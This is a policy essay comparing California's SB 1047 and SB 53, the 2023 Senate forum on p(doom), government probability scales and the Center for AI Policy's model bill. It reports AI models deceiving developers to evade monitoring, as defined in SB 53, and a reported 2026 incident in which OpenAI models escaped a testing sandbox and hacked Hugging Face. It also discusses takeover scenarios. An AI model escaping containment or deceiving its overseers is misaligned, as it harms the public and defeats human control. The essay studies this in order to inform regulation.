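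Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop and campaigned for it. They were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation that had employed Wasil and published the extinction statement.

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without it:

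- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- anything comparably severe

Before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform as well, a developer had to ask whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy it held. It could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", would use the capability to cause critical harm. That last phrase came closer to the fear of an AI takeover expressed on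 the forums than anything in the final bill.

In a later draft, the California Legislature asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability. By August the term "hazardous capability" had gone, and the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), relied on "critical harm", which the February draft had used only as a name for the listed harms. The final version required developers to take "reasonable care" not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm, and barred them from releasing one that did. Developers no longer had to rule out anything about a model that did not yet exist, and judges knew the standard of reasonable care from negligence cases. The change of term therefore came with a change of policy that made the bill easier on developers.

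The remaining duties were still heavy. Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled, taking into account whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just above the bill's cost threshold of $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

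Neither the February nor the August version of SB 1047 mentions extinction. In the bill's opening findings, which hardly changed between the two versions, legislators warned that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might "be used to create novel threats", such as weapons of mass destruction. The sentence starts with AI outside human control and ends with people misusing it. The press followed the emphasis on misuse, and Fortune (2024) described a bill against "nefarious purposes, such as cyberattacks or to perfect biological weapons".

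### The campaign and the veto

Silicon Valley fought SB 1047 hard. Zeff (2025) recalled in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that tech leaders warned it would stifle America's AI boom, and that a San Francisco hacker house later threw an "SB 1047 Veto Party". Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step in a state matter.

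Some opponents attacked the bill's premise as well as its cost. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and investor, complained that it created liability for science-fiction risks, and others called its supporters doomers. These labels fit the sponsors better than the text, most of which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and company paperwork. The Center for AI Safety was best known for a sentence about extinction, which opponents remembered even though the bill didn't use the word.

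The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main reason, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

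Language played little part in Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He did not object to the term "critical harm", and he used "catastrophic harm" himself. He wrote that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He came closest to the science-fiction charge when he praised other bills for regulating "specific, known risks", which implied that SB 1047's risks were less well established. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's reply that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence.

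Newsom's veto message is a public justification, so it may not give the reason that mattered most. He could have sent the same message whether the argument about thresholds or the companies' lobbying persuaded him.

### Transparency and evidence

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. It called for whistleblower protections and transparency about how companies develop models (CalMatters, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

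Ziosi and colleagues credit the experts with first outlining the "trust but verify" approach, named after a phrase that Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The approach is meant to address what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but the harm may happen while they wait for proof.

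Wiener built SB 53 around these ideas. In the law's findings, as reproduced in AGORA, the legislature praises the experts' "sound principles" and refers to a "robust and transparent evidence environment". The law's short title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom had refused in his veto message to sign a bill without an empirical basis. The new vocabulary gave him an answer to that objection, since SB 53 would collect the evidence.

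The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
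- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

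Only the last can happen without anybody coming to harm.

### Words and duties

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the danger | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
| Model acting on its own | Crimes committed with limited human oversight | Crimes committed with no meaningful oversight, and evading control |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | No such duty |
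| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Large developer follows the safety framework it wrote and published |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Large developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Top penalty | A share of the cost of training | $1 million per violation |

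Legislators described the danger more bluntly in SB 53 than in SB 1047, while imposing lighter duties. They named "loss of control" in SB 53's findings and wrote about models that deceive their developers, neither of which they had done in SB 1047. Softer language about the danger therefore cannot explain why Newsom signed SB 53. Legislators did use gentler words for the remedy, such as "transparency" and "framework".

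Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 also do not explain well why he signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticised, and it places its heavier duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. It would still miss a small, specialised model that was more dangerous than the large ones, and its duties do not depend on whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. But it dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the damages for breaking that ban, the annual audit and the shutdown duty.

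The bill lost more duties in the last weeks before passage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener made or accepted changes that limited whistleblower protection to staff in critical safety roles, excluding freelancers, board members and thousands of junior employees. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

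Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to that bill.

No bill combined SB 1047's duties with SB 53's vocabulary, so comparing the two cannot fully settle whether Newsom signed SB 53 because of its duties or its wording. The political setting had also changed, since a year had passed and Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen. But the evidence suggests that the change in duties mattered more. If the new vocabulary helped, it was probably by letting Newsom sign without seeming to reverse himself. "Transparency" was also partly just an accurate name for what remained in SB 53 once the liability was gone.

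### The threat that the bill did not name

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in a 2025 LessWrong discussion that SB 1047 alluded to extinction only faintly, if at all, although that was the threat that worried many of its supporters. He guessed that the drafters would have written something very different if they had believed the public already knew how reckless the race to superintelligence was.

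Soares recalled recommending a bill that openly addressed the looming danger scientists and industry leaders had described and imposed duties proportionate to it. He remembered thinking it would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. He thought SB 1047 led people to believe that nobody could mention AI killing everyone and be taken seriously, and that annual safety reports would deal with most of the problem. He also thought the bill might have helped turn Ted Cruz and JD Vance against what they saw as an attempt to regulate a normal young industry.

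One participant answered that the people they knew who had worked on the bill were quite willing to call the lack of constraints on AI companies ridiculous. The participant argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack, and that it was hard to see who would have switched sides to support it. The AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against SB 1047 certainly would not have. The participant also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover despite its omissions. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill with a different focus, not the same bill with more restrictions. He added that, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with different content might have had a better chance.

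Soares is right about the text, and the February draft's reference to "the covered model itself" suggests that the drafters had his kind of danger in mind and later removed the clearest sign of it. His point about annual reports is weaker for SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release some models, and applies much better to SB 53. SB 53 also gives some support to his view of what a legislature will accept, since Newsom signed a law that openly mentions loss of control. But an incident that kills 51 people is far from extinction, and California's legislators have never voted on the sentence he wanted.

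### New York and Illinois

Other states borrowed SB 53's vocabulary and sometimes SB 1047's duties. New York's amended RAISE Act shares California's terms "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident", but its 72-hour deadline matches SB 1047's. Illinois's SB 315 includes the independent audits that California had dropped. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had suggested that matching laws would be harder to challenge under federal pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. That gave legislators a reason to copy the terms even where they wanted stricter rules.

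### Enforcement

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had done so when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company need only choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

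SB 53 faced a more serious test in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. Nobody had died or been injured, so it did not count as a reportable loss of control. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours, because that bill covered critical failures of controls and models acting without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm.

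Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill. A spokeswoman for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI had already asked for an update on 22 August. The company had opposed the law before it passed, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI now wanted the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026) in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*.

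Newsom also moved towards the bill he had vetoed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that by early October he had signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. SB 1047 would have barred developers from starting to train a model until they had the ability to shut it down.

The public cannot yet tell how much SB 53 has revealed. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its anonymised summaries until 2027.

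On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleged a public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer and business statute. Neither that article nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) lists SB 53 among the grounds. The state's largest legal action over a rogue AI therefore seems to rest on law older than either of Wiener's bills.

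Bonta still avoided the forums' language. He said that accounts of the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singled out his company for a problem that every major lab had found. He added, "We take misalignment seriously." Neither of California's bills uses the word "misalignment".

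## Stating the chance of catastrophe to legislators

On 6 December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, 17 guests met US senators at a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer and his three partners in the Senate's AI inquiry held these private round tables because he thought committee hearings were not enough. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), the original plan placed alignment in a session on transparency.

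In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promised a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". Miller reported that Schumer then gave each guest 30 seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for AGI. The question is not in the prepared text, but people in the room also described it to reporters for Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer confirmed to them that the topic had come up but declined to give a number. Three months later Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reminded one of the other hosts on stage that he had faced the question at the forum.

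The answers are harder to establish, because the forum had no cameras. One participant told Axios that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, gave a double-digit figure but told Miller that he saw little use in an exact one. He thought the odds were unacceptable whether they were those of a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette. Stuart Russell rejected the question, telling Miller that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people are choosing what will happen, not forecasting the weather. A p(doom) is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what they assume governments will do, and the senators asking for it were among those who would decide that.

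Russell also said that several guests had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Outsiders can't check this without a transcript. Even if he was right, some of them may have invested in AI because they saw no danger.

### Words on paper

Senator Schumer's office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists written statements by 15 of the 17 guests. Several of the guests most worried about AI described the chance of catastrophe in words instead of numbers. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, referred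 to "an unacceptable risk" and wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, described models that might cause large-scale destruction by acting against their designers' intent, but gave no probability. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023), he said that safe AI might turn out to be easy to build but argued for preparing in case it did not.

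The sceptics attacked the quality of the evidence. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) complained that claims of doom had "minimal or no data" behind them. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, compared them to the old fear that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023), she nevertheless defined existential harm in nearly the words Bostrom had used in 2002, and proposed an institute to detect AGI if anyone built it.

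Of these seven guests, the only one to put a number on extinction in writing was Andrew Ng, who thought the danger negligible. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke one takeover scenario into three steps and guessed at each:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1 per cent)
- other leading systems fail to notice it and stop it (less than 1 per cent)
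- the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone within 100 years (less than 1 per cent)

Multiplied together, these come to one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, and he asked Congress to fund agencies that could do such calculations properly. The result depends on the guesses, and someone who put the three steps at 10, 50 and 50 per cent would get 2.5 per cent, 250,000 times higher. Ng's total also covers only one route to extinction. But a staffer could see which step she doubted, which she could not do with a p(doom) given in 30 seconds.

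A senator used the forums' shorthand, and the head of the institute closest to those forums did not want to dwell on a number, which reversed their usual roles. Schumer ended the session by calling alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk" (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, 2023). *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* reproduces a passage from the senators' later report on their nine forums, which mentions "potential doomsday scenarios" alongside changes to the workforce and gives no odds.

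### Whether the numbers mean anything

Forum writers state probabilities because two people can both call a disaster "possible" when one means 2 per cent and the other 40. Using numbers makes the disagreement clear, and writers can revise them as evidence comes in. Most of these writers follow the Bayesian view that a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something, so they can assign one even to an event that can happen only once. They also need probabilities to calculate expected value, which involves multiplying the size of a loss by its probability.

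Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They accepted that proof of the danger may come too late to prevent it. But they said governments have to set priorities, and do not spend much on the threat of alien invasion, for example.

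Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways of justifying a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nobody has a record of similar species that built superintelligence. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves personal judgement, and they thought that stating it as a number made it seem more reliable than it was. A good record of forecasting elections and other ordinary events reveals little about whether somebody can tell a 1 per cent risk of extinction from one in a million. They added that a state needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts what they do, and they favoured policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

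The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian ideas. This misses much of the objection, because someone can coherently believe the chance is 10 per cent and still have no way to show a senator why it isn't 1 per cent. Defenders of forecasting argued more convincingly that people who publish numbers about AI progress build up a record that others can check, although that record will cover smaller and nearer events than extinction.

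Another reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is small enough to leave alone, or that strict limits on AI are unnecessary, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argued. The objection is therefore strongest against basing a budget or a ban on one person's figure. It is weaker against a scientist who tells a senator "I think it's about one in ten" as a report of his own belief, which the senator can weigh against other scientists' beliefs.

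### How governments write "10 per cent"

After the forum, Todd Young, one of the Republican hosts, told the Washington Examiner that risk came in many gradations, and that he wanted "not just a vocabulary but also a methodology" for measuring them. Intelligence agencies already had a vocabulary. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main products in 1976, but American analysts now mostly use words that stand for ranges. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to choose among seven terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) through "very unlikely" (5 to 20) and "unlikely" (20 to 45) to "almost certain" (95 to 99).

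Analysts must also explain where their uncertainty comes from and what would change it. They state their confidence separately from the likelihood, because they can judge an event "very unlikely" on excellent evidence or on almost none. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, thought that analysts seldom use the scale and that a plain "likely" is usually enough.

British intelligence analysts use the probability yardstick, which has seven terms. A "remote chance" means up to about 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" about 10 to 20, and "realistic possibility" about 40 to 50. The yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, so no term covers 7 per cent.

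The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, is meant for people who prepare for emergencies. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version once extremely unlikely variations are excluded. In the 2023 edition, the pandemic scenario had half the population falling ill and up to 840,000 deaths. Officials then score each scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. They judge likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for attacks.

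Suppose that an adviser believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill most of humanity by the end of 2050.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Forum post | "I'd say 10%, but you could talk me into 3% or 30%." |
| US intelligence assessment | "AI is very unlikely to kill most of humanity by the end of 2050. We have low confidence in this judgement because nothing comparable has happened." |
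| UK intelligence assessment | "It is highly unlikely that AI will kill most of humanity by the end of 2050." |
| National Risk Register | Likelihood 3 out of 5, impact 5 out of 5 |

The versions in intelligence analysts' language are accurate, but they sound like reasons to move on to another subject. The scales measure only likelihood, so analysts use the same "very unlikely" for a coup in a small country and for human extinction. The scales are also coarse at the low end. Ng's estimate of one in ten million is far below the bottom of the American scale, but the difference between it and 1 per cent matters enormously when everyone could die.

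The register's likelihood score depends on when the danger is expected. Spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050, a 10 per cent risk is about 2 per cent in any five years, which scores 3. If the adviser expected all the danger in the next five years, it would score 4, the same as a pandemic. The top impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so extinction could not score higher on impact than a very bad flood. An official would probably leave extinction out, because no emergency service can plan for it, and enter something survivable instead, such as an AI system shutting down hospitals and power stations for weeks. That would be a different claim from the adviser's. In 2023 the government avoided the problem by treating AI as a chronic risk, outside the scored table.

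The same words can also suggest different probabilities in different governments. A British official who knows the yardstick might take Bengio's "distinct possibility" to mean close to an even chance, while an American senator might take it to mean a much lower one.

### Low probability, high cost

In March 2024 Casado put the forum's question to Young at his firm's conference. According to the transcript in *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024), Young answered "low, but not non-existent". He said most doomsday scenarios were "low probability, high cost", and that the first step in hedging against them was to study them before taking more costly action.

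Young was giving his own estimate, and he may have agreed with the sceptics. But his answer also shows how easily people can treat a stated probability of AI catastrophe as just another remote danger. Scientists and sellers of get-rich schemes both often tell people to act on a tiny chance because the stakes are huge, and people sensibly learn to ignore this argument. An advocate who adds "even if the chance is small" to seem moderate risks being ignored for the same reason, and misstates his own view if he believes the chance is 10 per cent.

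A 10 per cent risk is very large by the standards governments apply elsewhere. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most that an industrial hazard may impose on members of the public. The adviser's estimate works out at about one in 230 a year for most people alive, more than 40 times that limit. Somebody who accepts the estimate would want action even without considering future generations, so the main dispute is over whether to accept it.

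### Ten to 25 per cent of what?

Advocates still give Congress numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophe. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a 2026 guide for volunteers that accompanies Alon Torres's briefing printouts, advises against using jargon or leading with doom. It does not use the term "p(doom)", but under "Key stats to drop" it suggests citing a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe — per Anthropic CEO", with no date, citation or time span.

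The figure probably comes from an interview that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave on Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023, two months before Kaplan's statement to the Senate. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. He included models going wrong by themselves, misuse by people or countries, and conflicts that AI might provoke. He set no deadline, and he stressed the 75 to 90 per cent chance that things would go very well. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent.

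The volunteers therefore have the range and the word "civilizational" right. But the same sheet asks them to seek a ban on superintelligence, so a staffer who hears the range alongside that request will probably take it for the chance that an uncontrollable AI kills everyone. Amodei did not say how much of his estimate came from that outcome. Isaac King's complaint that people use p(doom) for a dozen different quantities applies here, even though the term is no longer used.

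The sheet's second use of numbers is wrong. If a staffer objects that experts disagree, the volunteer is supposed to answer that they disagree only about how risky AI is, "10–50%", and how soon, and that "Even the floor is 10%." Ng's figure was one in ten million, and by Russell's account several guests at the Senate forum said zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, put it at 0.38 per cent. A staffer who has met one sceptical professor will know that some experts give figures below 10 per cent, and may then doubt the figure for Amodei too.

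The sheet's most memorable line, that nobody boards a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, also relies on the false floor. The comparison conveys well that 10 per cent is not small, but it leaves out that a passenger loses little by staying at home, whereas a legislator who halts AI gives up whatever benefits she expects from it and has to consider whether China will halt too. The odds of catastrophe do not settle those policy questions.

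Volunteers could keep Amodei's number and still give the staffer enough detail to check it. They could say, in about ten seconds, "In 2023 the head of Anthropic put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI, including misuse, at 10 to 25 per cent, and he didn't say by when."

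## The Center for AI Policy and the change from essay to bill text

Even a congressional staffer who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe needs a bill for her member to introduce. In spring 2023, staffers asked Akash Wasil for a draft bill, but he had none. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), founded that June, set out to write one and lobby Congress for it. As a 501(c)(4) non-profit, CAIP could campaign for particular bills and candidates under US tax law, but its donors could not deduct their gifts.

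### Two years of meetings

CAIP began as four volunteers with no political experience, and most left soon after the group made its first professional hires that winter. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, joined as legislative director and became executive director. He had been a rationalist and effective altruist for 15 years, but he hired lobbyists who had worked for members of both parties.

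In a May 2025 forum post, Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings. He wrote that CAIP met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for half an hour about once a quarter. The total averages roughly 50 meetings a quarter, so he must have meant a small group of people. To meet new staffers, CAIP also held happy hours and panels on subjects that offices already cared about, such as AI and music. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI.

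Many staffers had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. Green-Lowe found that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Proposing mandatory security audits led to more meetings, often with more senior staff. Staffers often asked what other groups thought of the policy, because offices prefer to back bills that can pass. CAIP therefore kept in touch with the music industry, open-source developers and academics, including people who disagreed with it.

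These descriptions of unnamed staffers come from an advocate, in a post that asked for donations. The best evidence in the post is that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. None of the bills passed, and outsiders can't check the claim because Green-Lowe said that naming the offices would breach Washington's norms. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. He saw the lack of other endorsers as a failure of the whole movement, since Congress could conclude that experts did not care.

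### The model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024, with a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer (Center for AI Policy, 2024). A month earlier, CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) had presented a version of the bill as matching part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI labs. The bill had no sponsor in Congress.

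The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, read the bill section by section and quoted much of it. (The title is a rude instruction to read the bill.) The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into four tiers:

- "Low-concern" systems, at first those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, would face no restrictions.
- "Medium-concern" systems would need a registered training plan and monthly tests, and the developer would have to stop training if a system scored 80 per cent on any of certain benchmarks.
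- "High-concern" systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of model weights and the release.
- "Extremely high-concern" systems would face rules that the new agency had 30 months to write.

The first threshold was a hundred times lower than California's, but it would only have triggered registration and testing. Panels of three officials would have decided on permits within 60 days. The draft called these officials "AI Judges", which could be misread as meaning machines. Developers would have been strictly liable for harm, and anyone who trained a system after the agency refused a permit could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years. In an emergency, the president could have seized model weights or halted AI work for up to a year before needing Congress's approval.

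The bill described the danger as "major security risks" without giving a probability, but it kept the word "aligned" from the forums. A developer seeking permission to release a system would have had to offer evidence that it was "robustly aligned". The agency would also have had to consider whether developers of the most dangerous systems had a mathematical proof of alignment. Most other texts, written by officials, had avoided asking an inspector to judge alignment, and CAIP would have left the new agency to work out how to judge it.

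The bill's language was milder than its effects in at least one place. It told officials to fairly consider both the risks and benefits of open-source systems, whose weights anyone can download. But thezvi pointed out that such a system would fail five of the eight tests for release, because its developer cannot monitor it, shut it down or stop people from changing it. He thought this was the right outcome for a dangerous model and that the drafters should have said so.

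### How policy analysts and bloggers received it

The published reactions came mainly from policy analysts and bloggers, not congressional staff. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said it was the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He quoted six paragraphs from it that he thought were designed to escape control by Congress and the courts.

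In one provision, the drafters tried to get around the ban on federal agencies reissuing a rule in substantially the same form after Congress rejects it. The bill would have let the agency count a rule as new if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. Even thezvi, who broadly supported the bill, agreed with Chilson about this and wanted the provision removed. He also noticed that a developer who went ahead without ever asking for a permit would commit a misdemeanour, while one who went ahead after being refused would commit a felony.

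An acquaintance with experience of getting political work done helped him. The acquaintance called the bill a very good first version but thought creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake. On LessWrong, one user feared that promoting a bill without a sponsor would make AI governance look bad and narrow the range of ideas politicians would consider, though the user also saw integrity in doing so.

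The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) rewrote the bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on officials. Independent auditors would certify frontier systems, and a renamed Frontier AI Administration would review the audits. Green-Lowe described this as "a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems". The agency could still stop a release by withholding a permit until the company added safeguards.

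The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did not tone down its description of the danger in the same way. Its *Model Legislation* (2025), a web page for congressional offices, warned of risks that could "kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse", including an AI that escapes human oversight and takes over the world's resources, but did not use the terms "x-risk" or "misalignment". An office that found the full bill too ambitious could use part of it without crediting CAIP, or choose from three "bite-sized" policies in a separate plan, one of which would protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

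Green-Lowe's tone depended on the reader. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to review advanced models for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* said the bill offered "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". Five months later, Green-Lowe told readers of a forum that the bill did nothing about AI that might be misaligned with human values. This criticism is compatible with the earlier praise, but Green-Lowe made it only there.

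### One policy in three genres

Green-Lowe was responsible for writing CAIP's model bill and also defended it on the forums, so his work shows how the same policy is presented differently in bill text and in forum posts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on how Congress should regulate frontier AI, falls between these two genres.

| | Green-Lowe's post (2025) | CSIS report | Model bill (2024), "medium-concern" systems |
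|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Roughly 10,000 words | A full report with a summary in front | About 90 words for the definition |
| Opening | His name, his job and the group's mission | The Trump administration's turn towards deregulation | The term it defines |
| Uncertainty | Compares the chances of three propositions | "could, in theory" | Covers systems with "a small chance" of becoming dangerous |
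| Request | Donate within 30 days | Let state rules develop and use them in federal law | Register the training plan and test every month |
| Who must act | The reader | Congress, in line with the White House's AI plan | The developer, under a named agency |

Green-Lowe's three propositions concern the race with China. Proposition A is that China is rational enough to avoid building misaligned superintelligence. Proposition B is that a country could race recklessly and still get an AI that shared its values. Proposition C is that three extra weeks of testing would let China overtake the United States. He argued that a moderate chance of A outweighed the very small chance that both B and C were true. Forum readers can dispute each step, but the argument contains no proposal for a legislator to vote on.

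Bill drafters also have doubts, and they handle them by specifying who will decide later. CAIP's drafters required the agency to review its thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year. CSIS could write "in theory" to warn readers that a recommendation may fail, but a drafter has to choose which official will correct the mistake and by what date.

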